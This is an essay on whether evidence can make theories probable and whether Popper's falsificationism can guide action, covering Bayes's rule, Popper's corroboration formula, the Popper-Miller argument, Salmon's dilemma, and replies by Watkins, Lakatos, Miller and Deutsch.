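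## Can evidence make a theory more probable?

Most people would say that past readings support our beliefs about clocks and pendulums in the same way, by making them more probable. Norton recounts that Russell and Reichenbach both turned to probability in response to Hume. Popper refused to do so, holding that no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a universal law above zero.

### Bayes's rule

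The probability of rolling a six with a fair die is 1/6. If we learn that the number is even, only 2, 4 and 6 remain, so the probability becomes 1/3. This is the conditional probability of a six given an even number. For any hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*,

*p*(*h* given *e*) = *p*(*h* and *e*) / *p*(*e*).

A rule named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject appeared in 1764, after his death, follows from this definition:

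*p*(*h* given *e*) = *p*(*e* given *h*) × *p*(*h*) / *p*(*e*).

Here *p*(*h*) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, meaning its probability before the evidence. Bayesians think that people should use this rule to revise their degrees of belief when they learn something new. Bayes may have been answering Hume. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026, *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*) cite evidence that Bayes had his result by about 1749, a year after the *Enquiry* appeared.

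If a law entails the evidence, *p*(*e* given *h*) is 1, and the rule divides the law's prior probability by that of the evidence. Suppose a birdwatcher gives a probability of 0.1 to the law that all the swans on a lake are white, and 0.5 to the first three she sees all being white. If they are, her probability for the law rises to 0.2. Any law with a prior probability above zero becomes more probable in this way when it entails evidence that wasn't already certain, so it seems that we can learn from experience by arithmetic alone.

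### Laws with no probability

The birdwatcher's lake contains a limited number of swans, but a law of nature covers endlessly many cases. In an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argues that the probability of such a law is zero. Suppose that each swan has a 0.99 chance of being white, whatever colour the others are. The chance that a thousand swans are all white is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. For two thousand it is about two in a billion. The chance approaches zero as the number of swans grows, as it would if each swan's chance were any other fixed figure below 1. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability, so if a law's prior is zero, evidence cannot raise it.

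The calculation treats the swans as independent, so the colour of one has no bearing on the colour of another. Popper thinks this is the only reasonable assumption before we have any evidence. He argues, quoting Hume in support, that if we suppose one white swan makes the next more likely to be white, we are assuming a connection between them that we can't establish by logic. The statistician Harold Jeffreys and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected that we could never learn from experience if such cases were independent. Popper replied that we learn by testing theories, and that a theory can become better corroborated while its probability stays at zero.

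But independence is a strong assumption too. Someone who has never eaten bread, gives each loaf an even chance of nourishing, and treats the loaves as independent must be more than 99.9 per cent sure that between 498,000 and 502,000 of the next million loaves will nourish. Logic alone doesn't justify that confidence either. Popper was right that assuming a connection between loaves is a factual assumption, but assuming there is no connection is a factual assumption as well.

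Popper has another argument that doesn't assume independence. Laplace assumed that every proportion of good loaves is initially equally likely. On that assumption, the probability that the first *n* loaves all nourish is 1/(*n* + 1), which also shrinks to zero as *n* grows. So after many nourishing loaves, Laplace's rule gives a high probability that the next loaf will nourish, but not that all loaves will. After a hundred nourishing loaves, the probability that the next hundred all nourish is 101/201, or about one half, and for the next ten thousand it is about 0.01.

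A Bayesian can avoid a probability of zero by reserving some prior probability for the law itself. Suppose she gives 1 per cent to "all bread of this sort nourishes" and spreads the other 99 per cent evenly over the possible proportions of nourishing loaves, as Laplace did. After a hundred nourishing loaves the law's probability is about 0.5, and after a thousand it is about 0.91. This breaks no rule of probability, so Popper's zero comes from the priors he considered.

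Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch had proposed something like this in 1921. They arranged possible laws in order of simplicity and gave the simpler ones more probability, for example 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second and 1/8 to the third. Popper objected that a simple law is often a special case of a more complicated one, and a special case can't be more probable than the general one. A straight line, for instance, is a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero. He is right that "the graph is a straight line" can't be more probable than "the graph is a straight line or a parabola". But Jeffreys can compare the straight line with only the graphs that curve, and the line can then be more probable. Jeffreys still has to explain why simpler laws should be more probable.

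### Why not aim for probable theories?

Popper's other reason for refusing probability was his preference for bold theories. Newton's theory entails a law about pendulums and a great deal about planets and tides, so it can't be more probable than the pendulum law alone. Yet physicists were right to prefer Newton's theory. Martin and colleagues give a medical example. The hypothesis that treated and untreated patients have exactly the same expected outcome is precise and easy to test, but statisticians often give it a probability of zero. The hypothesis that the expected outcomes differ by some amount then has a probability of one, but it gives a doctor almost no information.

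This does show that scientists aren't simply trying to believe the most probable thing they can, but few Bayesians need to deny that. Scientists can look for informative theories and also want evidence that makes those theories probable. Similarly, a prospector looks for gold rather than gravel, although gravel is far easier to find, and he still wants to know how likely he is to find it.

Bayes's rule even supports Popper's preference for risky tests. When a theory entails a prediction that turns out to be true, the theory's probability is multiplied by 1/*p*(*e*), where *p*(*e*) is the probability the prediction had beforehand. The theory becomes a hundred times more probable if *p*(*e*) was 0.01, but only about 1.1 times more probable if it was 0.9.

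### A formula for corroboration

Popper wanted to measure how well a theory has stood up to tests, and he argued that no probability could do this. In his example, learning that a die has landed on an even number raises the probability of "six" from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers that of "not six" from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports "six" and undermines "not six", yet "not six" is still more probable. So the probability of a statement, given some evidence, doesn't measure how far that evidence supports it.

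Popper called this result "clearly self-contradictory", which *Problems with Popper* (2012) takes as a sign that he misunderstood elementary probability. That seems unfair, because Popper says the figures themselves are far from paradoxical and the contradiction appears only if we identify support with probability. Carnap had used the same term for both. Bayesians can accept Popper's point by measuring support as the change in a hypothesis's probability, which is 1/6 for "six" and −1/6 for "not six".

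Popper's own measure is more complicated. In its simpler version, the degree to which evidence *e* corroborates a theory *h* is

*C* = [*p*(*e* given *h*) − *p*(*e*)] / [*p*(*e* given *h*) − *p*(*h* and *e*) + *p*(*e*)].

For the die, this gives 0.375 for "six" and about −0.18 for "not six". Evidence that contradicts a theory gives −1, and irrelevant evidence gives 0. A statement that can't be false, such as "it will rain or it won't", always scores 0, which fits Popper's view that passing a test has no value if failure was impossible.

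The formula also works for laws of zero probability, though Popper first had to rebuild the theory of probability so that *p*(*e* given *h*) has a value when *p*(*h*) is zero. Suppose that such a law entails the evidence. Then *p*(*e* given *h*) is 1, *p*(*h* and *e*) is 0, and the formula reduces to

*C* = [1 − *p*(*e*)] / [1 + *p*(*e*)].

If the evidence had a probability of 0.01, the law's corroboration is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. If the evidence had a probability of 0.9, the law's corroboration is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. An unexpected successful prediction therefore corroborates the law much more than an expected one, even though the law's probability is zero in both cases.

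Popper noticed that his degrees of corroboration can be very close to Laplace's probabilities. On Laplace's assumption, the evidence that a hundred loaves have all nourished had a prior probability of 1/101, so the corroboration of the law that all loaves nourish is 100/102. Laplace's probability that the next loaf will nourish is 101/102. Popper suggested that people found Laplace's rule satisfying because they confused corroboration with probability.

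Corroboration and probability are very different, however, as we can see by using Popper's preferred assumption of independence. If each swan has an even chance of being white, then after seven white swans the corroboration of "all swans are white" is 127/129, or about 0.98, but the probability that the eighth swan is white is still one half. On these figures, the law's high corroboration is no reason to expect another white swan.

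The reduced formula also depends on nothing about the law except that it entails the evidence, so the square-root law for pendulums gets the same score as the rival that agrees with it until the end of the year. Popper said that *C* measures corroboration only when the evidence reports sincere attempts to refute the theory, and that no formula could fully capture sincerity. But physicists can test both laws with equal sincerity before the year ends, and the scores will still be equal.

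### Two laws that fit equally well

Popper thought a similar tie refuted his opponents. Masrani (2021), in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, restates his argument with two laws. The first is that all swans are white, and the second is that all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white. Both entail that Austrian swans are white, so after white swans are observed there, Bayes's rule divides both priors by the same number. Suppose the priors are 0.02 and 0.001, and the observations had a probability of 0.04. The probabilities become 0.5 and 0.025. Both laws are now more probable, but the first is still twenty times as probable as the second.

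Popper called this result "shattering", because favourable evidence doesn't change which of the two laws is more probable. Masrani's arithmetic is correct, but his conclusion that probabilistic induction is impossible is too strong. Evidence can change which theory is more probable when the theories give that evidence different probabilities. One violet swan in Austria would eliminate both laws, and many white ones make both more probable than a law that half of Austria's swans are white. A Bayesian who starts out thinking the violet law far-fetched can also end up confident that swans elsewhere are white.

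The argument does show that this confidence depends on her prior, since the Austrian swans gave her no reason to prefer one law to the other. Popper can't use that against her without also explaining his own preference, because neither refutation nor his formula distinguishes between the two laws. As with the pendulum laws, he can call the exception pointless, but that isn't evidence against it.

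### The Popper-Miller argument

In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, Popper and David Miller (1983) argued that even when evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, none of the increase is inductive.

Any hypothesis *h* is equivalent to the combination of two weaker statements, "*h* or *e*" and "*h* or not *e*". For example, if *h* is "the die shows six" and *e* is "the die shows an even number", the weaker statements are "the die shows an even number" and "the die shows six or an odd number". When we learn *e*, the change in the probability of *h* is the sum of the changes in the probabilities of the two weaker statements.

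| Statement | True if the die shows | Before | Given "even" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | +1/6 |
| Six or even | 2, 4, 6 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| Six or not even | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

"Six or even" follows from "even" by deduction, so Popper and Miller regard its gain in probability as deductive. "Six or not even" has lost probability, and they regard it as the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, because it is the least we must add to "even" to deduce "six".

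Before we learn *e*, "*h* or not *e*" can be true either because *h* is true or because *e* is false. Learning *e* rules out the second possibility, and the statement's probability always changes by −[1 − *p*(*e*)] × [1 − *p*(*h* given *e*)], which is never positive. Popper and Miller conclude that evidence always counts against the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond it, and call this "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of the calculus of probability".

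Nobody disputes the algebra. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* sets out the usual objection, that "*h* or not *e*" doesn't include everything in *h* that goes beyond *e*. For example, if *h* is "the die shows six" and *e* is "the die shows an even number", then "more than three" follows from *h*. It doesn't follow from "six or even", since the die might show two, or from "six or not even", since it might show one. It follows only from the two combined. "More than three" goes beyond "even", yet learning "even" raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

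In 1987 Popper and Miller conceded the facts in such examples but denied that they mattered. They replied that whenever evidence positively supports a hypothesis, the two have some consequence in common. "More than three" and "even", for instance, both entail "more than three or even". They added that critics who believed in induction should find a better definition of what goes beyond the evidence. Intellectual Mathematics objects that this reply defends a different and much easier theorem. That seems right, because the original proof works only if their definition is correct, and "more than three" is a counterexample to that definition.

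Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, accepts the division for the sake of argument and disputes the other half of the proof. He thinks that the gain in "*h* or *e*" isn't purely deductive. Deduction guarantees that its probability will end at 1, but how far it rises depends on its starting probability, which logic doesn't settle. He constructs two cases with the same logical relations and the same loss in the probability of "*h* or not *e*". The evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis by 0.1 in one case and lowers it by 0.1 in the other, so logic can't explain the difference.

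In Hume's bread example, let *e* be "the first loaf nourishes" and *h* be "the second loaf nourishes". One eater starts with Laplace's assumption, and another treats the loaves as independent, each with an even chance of nourishing.

| Change on learning that the first loaf nourishes | Laplace's assumption | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two nourishes (*h* or *e*) | 2/3 to 1 | 3/4 to 1 |
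| The second nourishes or the first doesn't (*h* or not *e*) | 5/6 to 2/3 | 3/4 to 1/2 |
| The second nourishes (*h*) | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/2 to 1/2 |

For both eaters the first statement becomes more probable and the second less probable, just as Popper and Miller say. But the first eater now expects the second loaf to nourish her, while the other has learned nothing about it. Whether they learn anything from experience about an uneaten loaf depends on their priors. The Popper-Miller division is of the same sort in both cases, so it can't show that this kind of learning is impossible.

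### The assumption in the prior

The two eaters are extremes with many positions between them. Carnap described a family of rules for predicting the next case. With two possible outcomes, the probability of another success after *s* successes in *n* trials is (*s* + *k*)/(*n* + 2*k*), where we must choose the positive number *k*. Laplace's rule has *k* = 1, and Jeffreys favoured a prior that corresponds to *k* = 1/2. A larger *k* makes us learn more slowly, and the limit is the eater who never learns.

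| Choice of *k* | After 10 successes in 10 | After 100 in 100 | After 1,000 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.9995 |
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.524 |
| No limit (independence) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

People who start with the first two choices soon agree, whereas someone who chose 10,000 has barely changed their estimate after a thousand loaves. All of them obey the rules of probability, and so can someone who becomes less confident with each success. For example, a card player who has seen twenty cards dealt from a full pack, all of them red, should put the chance of another red at 6/32, because six of the remaining thirty-two cards are red. Bread presumably isn't like a pack of cards, but we didn't learn that from probability theory.

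Laplace knew that his rule depended on what else we know. Taking history to be 5,000 years old, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. He added that the odds would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti stated part of the assumption more exactly. He proved that if our probabilities for an endless series of loaves depend only on how many are good and bad, and not on their order, we must treat the loaves as draws from an urn whose proportion of good loaves may be unknown to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that indifference to order is a natural way to express Hume's idea that the past resembles the future. But this indifference isn't quite enough for learning. The eater who never learns is indifferent to order too, because she is certain from the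 start that the proportion is one half. To learn from bread, she must also be unsure what the proportion is.

Martin and colleagues try to do without a prior. They rate each possible proportion of successes by how well it fits the data, compared with other results that might have occurred. After ten successes in ten trials, their method leaves every proportion from 0.733 to 1 in a 95 per cent confidence set. They present this as an improvement on Laplace because the answer no longer depends on the choice of prior. But they assume that the trials are independent draws with a fixed chance of success, and they acknowledge that their conclusions have meaning only within that model. For Hume, the eater's difficulty was justifying the assumption that the chance would stay fixed.

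In 2011 Bayesians and followers of Popper argued about these matters on the web forum LessWrong, in *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism*. Some of the Bayesians appealed to Solomonoff induction, a theoretical scheme that gives higher prior probability to hypotheses expressible as shorter computer programs. One of Popper's defenders objected that the scheme ignores whether a hypothesis explains anything. Another participant, unconvinced by either side, pointed out that nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior, and that Popper's followers offer only words such as "criticism" when asked what should replace it. The main problem for Hume's purposes is that a preference for short programs is one more assumption about the unobserved world.

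A defender of Popper in the same debate argued that probabilities lead to a regress. If he is 99 per cent sure of something, he must ask how sure he is of that figure, then how sure he is of that answer, and so on. If every answer is 99 per cent, the product of the figures shrinks towards zero. This argument is mistaken because the product is the chance that every estimate in the series is right, not the chance that the original belief is true. Someone who knows that a die is loaded, but not how, can still sensibly give each face a probability of 1/6.

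Colin Howson, who defended Bayesian reasoning, seems to have drawn the right conclusion. In a passage from 2000 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that inductions are justified only as far as they follow soundly from "appropriate premises". The rules of probability resemble those of deductive logic. They let us infer something about the next loaf from a prior and a record of past loaves, but they can't supply the prior. Given Laplace's assumption, an eater is right to expect the next loaf to nourish her. But if she defends that assumption by pointing out that bread has been reliable so far, her argument is circular in the way Hume described.

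Popper would agree that the assumption is not a truth of logic and that experience cannot justify it, so he and Howson differ mainly over whether to make it. Making it removes one awkwardness in Popper's position, because someone whose prior allows past readings to support her trust in a clock can, by the same rule, let them support the square-root law for pendulums.

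## Can a falsificationist say which prediction to act on?

Popper refused to assume that the next loaf of bread is any more likely to nourish us because past loaves did, but a hungry person still has to decide whether to eat it. Popper called the problem of choosing which theory to act on "the pragmatic problem of induction", and answered that we should act on the theory that has stood up best to tests. Wesley Salmon asked why, since Popper also held that a theory's record in past tests gives no information about how it will do in future.

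Suppose that a woman on the tenth floor of a hotel wants to reach the street. She can walk down the stairs, or she can step out of the window, which is 30 metres up and much quicker. She can predict by deduction what would happen at the window:

- Near the ground, bodies without support accelerate downwards at 9.8 metres per second every second.
- The window is 30 metres above the street.
- So if she steps out, she will hit the street about two and a half seconds later, at about 24 metres per second (nearly 90 kilometres an hour).

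Popper gives the same account of prediction. Reports of past falls have no predictive content on their own, as Salmon noted in *Rational Prediction* (1981), so the prediction has to come from the law in the first line. But other laws also fit every observed fall, and some of them imply that she would land softly, so she needs a reason to use this law instead of one of those.

### Salmon's dilemma

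Salmon raised his objection to Popper at a conference in London in 1965. If a theory's corroboration is evidence about its future performance, Popper is inferring future success from past success, which is induction. If it isn't, corroboration gives the woman no reason to use one unrefuted law rather than another, and she can't use science to decide what to do.

John Watkins, another of Popper's colleagues, replied in 1968. He agreed that a statement about corroboration describes only past tests, but denied that this leaves people without guidance. Suppose somebody has to act on one of two incompatible hypotheses, and his hopes and fears don't favour either. He can't avoid the choice, because doing nothing is also an action. Watkins thought it would be rational for him to choose the better corroborated hypothesis, "since he has nothing else to go on".

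Salmon answered that he has plenty else to go on. He could toss a coin, choose the hypothesis with fewer letters, or take the one that comes first alphabetically. Watkins presumably meant that Salmon has nothing else *rational* to go on. But that assumes corroboration is a rational basis for the choice, which is what Salmon had asked him to show. Even if every other basis were irrational, it wouldn't follow that corroboration is rational.

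Popper endorsed Watkins's reply in 1974 and distinguished relying on a theory from preferring it as a basis for action. He held that we should rely on no theory, because nobody can show that any theory is true or reliable, but that we should prefer the best tested one as a basis for action. That theory appears to be the best so far in the light of critical discussion, and he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion.

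Salmon responded by asking what the theory is best for. He describes a physicist waiting for take-off near a boy with a helium balloon. The physicist predicted that the balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated, and a stewardess bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that it wouldn't. When the plane accelerated, the heavier air pressed towards the back of the cabin and pushed the balloon forward. The boy was only curious about what would happen. The prediction was also a good test of the theory that everything loose in a cabin moves backwards when a plane speeds up. But the physicist needed the prediction to be true to win the whisky.

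Someone testing a theory can learn as much from a false prediction as from a true one, so the best theory to test or to explain things with may be a poor one to act on. Critical discussion as Popper describes it could show at most that a theory is the best for testing and explaining, but the woman at the window needs a prediction to act on.

Popper also tried considering only proposals, such as "leave by the window", instead of theories. He argued that rational people want their proposals to survive criticism, and critics will use the best tested theories, so a proposal that ignores those theories will fail. He anticipated the question of why critics should use modern medicine, for instance, rather than phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. He answered that we should adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood severe criticism.

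Salmon objected that this does not answer someone who criticises Popper's own method. It also has the same weakness as the reasoning of the eater who expects the reverse of whatever has usually happened, because opposite rules can each recommend themselves. Popper's rule may well recommend itself if critical discussion has survived criticism. But a rule to adopt whichever methods have fared worst under criticism would also recommend itself, once it had fared worst.

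### Fortune cookies and a no-smoking sign

In *Objective Knowledge* Popper argued that a practical belief in the results of science isn't irrational, because no alternative method is more rational. Salmon gives a parallel argument that a practical belief in the predictions in fortune cookies isn't irrational, because nothing is more rational. If the sceptic is right that no method of prediction has any rational support, both claims are true. If the woman opens a cookie and reads "You will land softly," Popper needs to show that physics is a more rational guide than the cookie, but he has argued only that nothing is more rational than physics.

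Popper also objected to Salmon's wording, saying that theories have predictive import and statements about corroboration have none, although such statements "motivate and justify" our preference for some theories. In reply, Salmon distinguished predictive content from predictive import. A statement has predictive content if some of its consequences concern the future. "This law has passed a thousand tests" has none. Rules and requests have none either, since they don't entail any statements. But a notice reading "No smoking, please" can have a considerable effect on whether anyone smokes in the room, and Salmon calls this predictive import.

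The rule "act on the best corroborated theory" has a great deal of predictive import, because everyone who follows it will take the stairs. Popper therefore can't defend it by pointing out that statements about corroboration have no predictive content. He has to explain why we should follow it rather than the rule "act on the worst corroborated theory". Salmon says he is asking only for some reason for the preference, not for certainty.

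Salmon seems to have won this exchange. Popper could consistently have said that nobody has a reason to expect the stairs to be safer, and he sometimes comes close to saying so, but he could not then add that corroboration justifies a practical preference.

Watkins later tried to fill the gap by arguing that we can use evidence, without any induction, to prefer the principle that acting on well corroborated theories works better over the whole of human history than acting on badly corroborated ones. *Watkins and the pragmatic problem of induction* (1989) objects that the whole of human history is irrelevant, since nobody has to act in the past. If well corroborated theories had served people best for five thousand years but were going to serve them worst for the next fifty, Watkins's principle would still be true, but following it from now on would be a disaster for everyone alive. The paper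 adds that Watkins's case against a rival principle, which concerns only the future, presupposes induction.

Norton finds a similar gap in corroboration itself. Popper counts a successful prediction in a theory's favour only if it was risky, meaning that without the theory we should have expected something else. Norton objects that this already requires rational predictions. Popper could reply that scientists deduce their expectations from the theory they accepted before. But that deduction shows only what the older theory implies, not that they should have expected it to come true.

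### A law of gravity that changes at midnight

Salmon suspected that Popper relied on induction without admitting it. Popper, a realist, thought that anyone who believes in an external world believes in a cosmos rather than a chaos, and so in regularities. Salmon took this to be a version of the uniformity principle. Critical Rationalism's *Criticism of Salmon on Popper*, a blog post defending Popper, replies that Popper's realism is a guess like any other, and that believing in regularities doesn't imply that observations show which regularities hold.

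The reply is correct, but it is little help to the woman in the hotel, as an example from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman shows. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

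We can treat a law of gravity in the same way. I will call the ordinary law the steady law. The midnight law matches it in everything up to midnight tonight, but implies that afterwards all unsupported bodies will drift down at half a metre per second. The woman plans to leave in the morning.

| Law | Falls before midnight | Stepping out in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Steady law | Acceleration of 9.8 m/s² | She lands after 2.5 seconds at 24 m/s |
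| Midnight law | Acceleration of 9.8 m/s² | She lands after 60 seconds at 0.5 m/s |

Every apple that has dropped from a tree has tested both laws and refuted neither, so Popper's formula gives them the same degree of corroboration. They are equally bold, since each rules out every kind of fall except one at any given time. Both also describe regularities, so believing in regularities is no reason to prefer either.

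Watkins held that scientists need good reasons to prefer a hypothesis only over rivals that somebody has proposed, not over all possible rivals. So they need no good reason to prefer the steady law to the midnight law until someone proposes the midnight law. Popper can still reject the midnight law as pointless, just as he can reject the pendulum law that changes at the end of the year. Rejecting pointless laws is a sound rule for running a science, but it doesn't help the woman predict what will happen to her in the morning.

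A sensible follower of Popper would tell her to drop a pen out of the window after midnight. If the pen fell fast, that would refute the midnight law. But it wouldn't refute a law that says pens will fall fast and people will drift from tomorrow on. As with the pendulum, some such rival will survive any test.

Nobody would take such a law seriously, but rejecting it because no law of nature has ever behaved like that relies on past cases. Popper's followers have tried several other ways to justify choosing the stairs.

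### A whiff of inductivism

Lakatos advised Popper to accept "a whiff of 'inductivism'". In a paper written for the same volume as Popper's 1974 replies, Lakatos pointed out that Popper gives rules for the game of science and also says that science aims at truth, but never connects the two. A scientist could follow the rules perfectly and get no closer to the truth. Lakatos wanted Popper to add a principle that a theory's corroboration is a fallible sign of its verisimilitude, Popper's word for how close a theory is to the truth.

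He compared corroborated theories to the birds that Columbus's sailors saw above their ship, which suggested that land was near. He admitted that the comparison fails in one respect, since the sailors could find out whether there was land, but only God could compare our best theories with the truth.

Popper's regress argument doesn't refute such a principle, because Lakatos offers it only as a guess. Popper already lets scientists accept observation reports by decision, so Lakatos asks why they shouldn't accept this principle in the same spirit. Without it, he says, corroboration is just an honorific title in a game. He adds that Popper and Watkins, who both wanted a scientific outlook on life, then can't explain how science could guide life.

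People can check a disputed report of a swan, but not Lakatos's principle. He conceded this, and also that the principle was thin and ad hoc. It explains why we play the game of science but gives us no way to criticise how we play it. He quoted Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of theft over honest toil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) adds that Lakatos's own method for appraising science also needs such a principle, and that his looks much like the one he had scorned when Russell proposed it.

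In 1974 David Miller and the Czech logician Pavel Tichý separately proved that, on Popper's definition of verisimilitude, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. Popper had wanted to say that Newton's theory, though false, was closer to the truth than Kepler's, and his definition did not allow this.

If the woman accepts Lakatos's principle, she can say that physics is probably a better guide than the cookie. But she still can't choose between the steady law and the midnight law, because they have the same corroboration. She needs a principle that also favours laws without arbitrary changes, and that assumes much more than a "whiff" of inductivism.

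Peter Jones, a critic commenting on the post at Critical Rationalism, suggested that a follower of Popper could simply conjecture that past regularities will continue, and then use induction like everybody else. Alan Forrester answered that this conjecture is already false, since Newtonian mechanics is a regularity that didn't continue. Jones asked when a law of nature had ever stopped working. Jones is right on this point, because Newton's laws had always been slightly wrong, and they are as accurate about falling apples now as they were in 1700. But Forrester has a point too. The conjecture is useless until somebody says which regularities will continue, and the midnight law also describes a regularity that agrees with every observation so far.

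### Reasons for believing

Alan Musgrave thinks that Popper can answer Hume without any principle about the world. He rejects the assumption, common among Hume's readers, that a reason for believing something must be a reason for thinking it true or probable. On his view, it is reasonable to believe the hypothesis that has best withstood serious criticism. Withstanding criticism justifies the act of believing the hypothesis, but doesn't make the hypothesis any more likely to be true.

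So the woman is reasonable to believe that she would hit the street at 24 metres per second, and to take the stairs. If the law of gravity did change at midnight, her belief would have been false but still reasonable, just as a jury's verdict can be reasonable but wrong.

The comparison with a jury also shows the difficulty. We think it reasonable to believe a careful verdict because careful juries are more often right than careless ones. If they weren't, it would be hard to see why anyone should prefer their verdicts. Musgrave can't say that well-criticised hypotheses are more often true than others, because that would be the inductive principle he is trying to do without. He can say that his rule about belief has stood up to criticism best, but then the rule supports itself, as Popper's did.

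Musgrave is right that Hume's argument doesn't by itself show that nobody should hold such beliefs. But Crispin Wright and Peter Strawson used the same point to defend induction, and it isn't clear why it should favour Popper's rule about criticism over the ordinary rule that we should expect what has usually happened.

### The absence of criticism

David Miller thinks the woman doesn't need a reason in favour of the stairs. He argued in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007) that justification, to any degree, is not even important to rationality. We should ask how to expose the faults in our theories instead of what the theories are based on. The proposal to leave by the window has a serious fault, since it conflicts with a theory we accept. If nobody can find such a fault in the proposal to take the stairs, she can take them.

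The post at Critical Rationalism applies this to aircraft. Designers use the best available theories of aerodynamics because otherwise they couldn't explain why their design conflicts with what they think about the air it will fly in. They also fit a flight recorder so that people can find out what happened if something goes wrong. This describes careful engineering well, but a passenger about to board wants to know whether this plane will stay up. The recorder doesn't help with that question, because it is useful only after something has gone wrong.

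Miller's method does rule out the window if the woman has accepted the steady law. If she had accepted the midnight law, the same method would rule out the stairs, which are slow and tiring and have no advantage over a gentle descent. So her choice depends on which law she guesses, and Miller says that guesses need no support. He could fairly add that a true guess will save her, and that a fatal decision is no better for being justified.

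In *The Objectives of Science*, Miller compares the usual view of science to an academic career, in which a new theory has a provisional post and gains tenure by passing tests. He thinks this tenure is worthless, because a theory that has passed tests can still fail the next one. He wishes somebody would tell him why it is useful to know that a hypothesis has been confirmed, beyond knowing that nothing has refuted it.

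In the hotel window example, nothing has refuted the steady law or the midnight law, so it would be very useful to know if the evidence supported one more than the other. Miller is entitled to say that no such support exists, but it is odd to say that nobody would have any use for it.

Some of Popper's defenders think Miller goes too far. Sepetyi (2021), in *Karl Popper's solution to the problem of induction*, argues that Popper gave up only the search for absolute justification, because every premise would need another premise to support it, and that he still wanted reasons for preferring one theory to its rivals. On this reading, Miller's version of rationality without reasons is a misunderstanding and leads to absurd consequences. Sepetyi also denies that Popper thought past experience irrelevant to prediction. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse uses past observations of the moon's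 position, together with a theory that she didn't infer from observations.

Sepetyi's reading fits what Popper said about justified preferences. It also raises Salmon's question again, because the woman can ask whether her reasons for preferring the steady law are reasons for expecting it to hold tomorrow. Popper's method assumes that there are laws of nature, and Sepetyi suggests that inference to the best explanation can justify this assumption. That seems a sensible addition, but Popper rejected Darwin's use of this kind of inference, and such inference is induction in the wide sense.

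### Better explanations

The physicist David Deutsch, who defends much of Popper's philosophy, relies on explanation more directly. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) he imagines a conversation with a sceptic about whether to jump from the Eiffel Tower. The sceptic proposes a rival to the ordinary theory of gravity, and Deutsch answers that the rival is just the ordinary theory with an unexplained exception. It solves no problem that the ordinary theory leaves open, and it creates the new problem of why the exception should occur. We can therefore reject it by argument before we test it.

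In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch says that a good explanation is hard to vary. The midnight law fails this standard badly, because its proposer could replace midnight with noon, or make the drift upward, and the law would be no worse. Forrester argues similarly at Critical Rationalism that "Poseidon causes the sea to be rough" is a bad explanation, since it leaves out how Poseidon does it and why no other god should be involved.

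This is the first of these proposals to separate the two laws, and it is probably most people's real reason for ignoring the midnight law. Goodman would have questioned the word "exception", though. Suppose a community says that a body "drops" if it accelerates before midnight or drifts afterwards. In their language, the midnight law is that all unsupported bodies always drop, and the steady law needs a clause about midnight. Deutsch replies that languages embody theories, so inventing a word doesn't remove the need to explain what happens at midnight. That seems right, but it means we judge explanations by theories we already hold.

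The harder question is why tomorrow's events should agree with good explanations. If a good explanation is more likely to be true than a bad one, then Deutsch is inferring what we haven't seen from how well a theory explains what we have. He can rightly say that he has avoided the crude rule that whatever has happened will happen again, but his inference is still induction in the wide sense. If being a good explanation is no sign of truth, the woman has no reason to expect a hard landing, even if the steady law is the better explanation.

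### Acting against the best theory

In *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, Danny Frederick argues that Popper should never have given practical advice, because his answer to the pragmatic problem contradicts his answer to the logical one. Popper's logic of science encourages scientists to try to refute the best tested theory. In doing so they act against the theory, since refuting it is impossible if it is true. But his answer to the pragmatic problem requires people to act in accordance with the best tested theory, and Frederick thinks this makes sense only if we assume that the theory will go on succeeding.

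Frederick gives two examples of people who did well to ignore the best theory of their day. Galileo built a telescope although Kepler's optics ruled it out, and Edison produced his electric light although scientists unanimously thought he couldn't. Frederick thinks we may rationally act on our best tested theories, since they may be true, or against them, since they may be false.

The first half of his argument is weaker than the second. A physicist who drops a weight to test the law of falling bodies also keeps her feet out of the way. She can consistently try to refute the law while relying on it, because the test wastes only an afternoon if the law is true, whereas standing under the weight could injure her. Edison likewise risked money and time on his lamp. So Popper could recommend acting on a theory when a mistake would be serious, and testing it when it wouldn't.

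Frederick is right, however, that the recommendation needs support. Popper once wrote that it is reasonable to act as though well tested laws will hold, "since we can have no better assumption to act upon". If he has no reason to think this assumption better than its rivals, he should say only that we may act on it.

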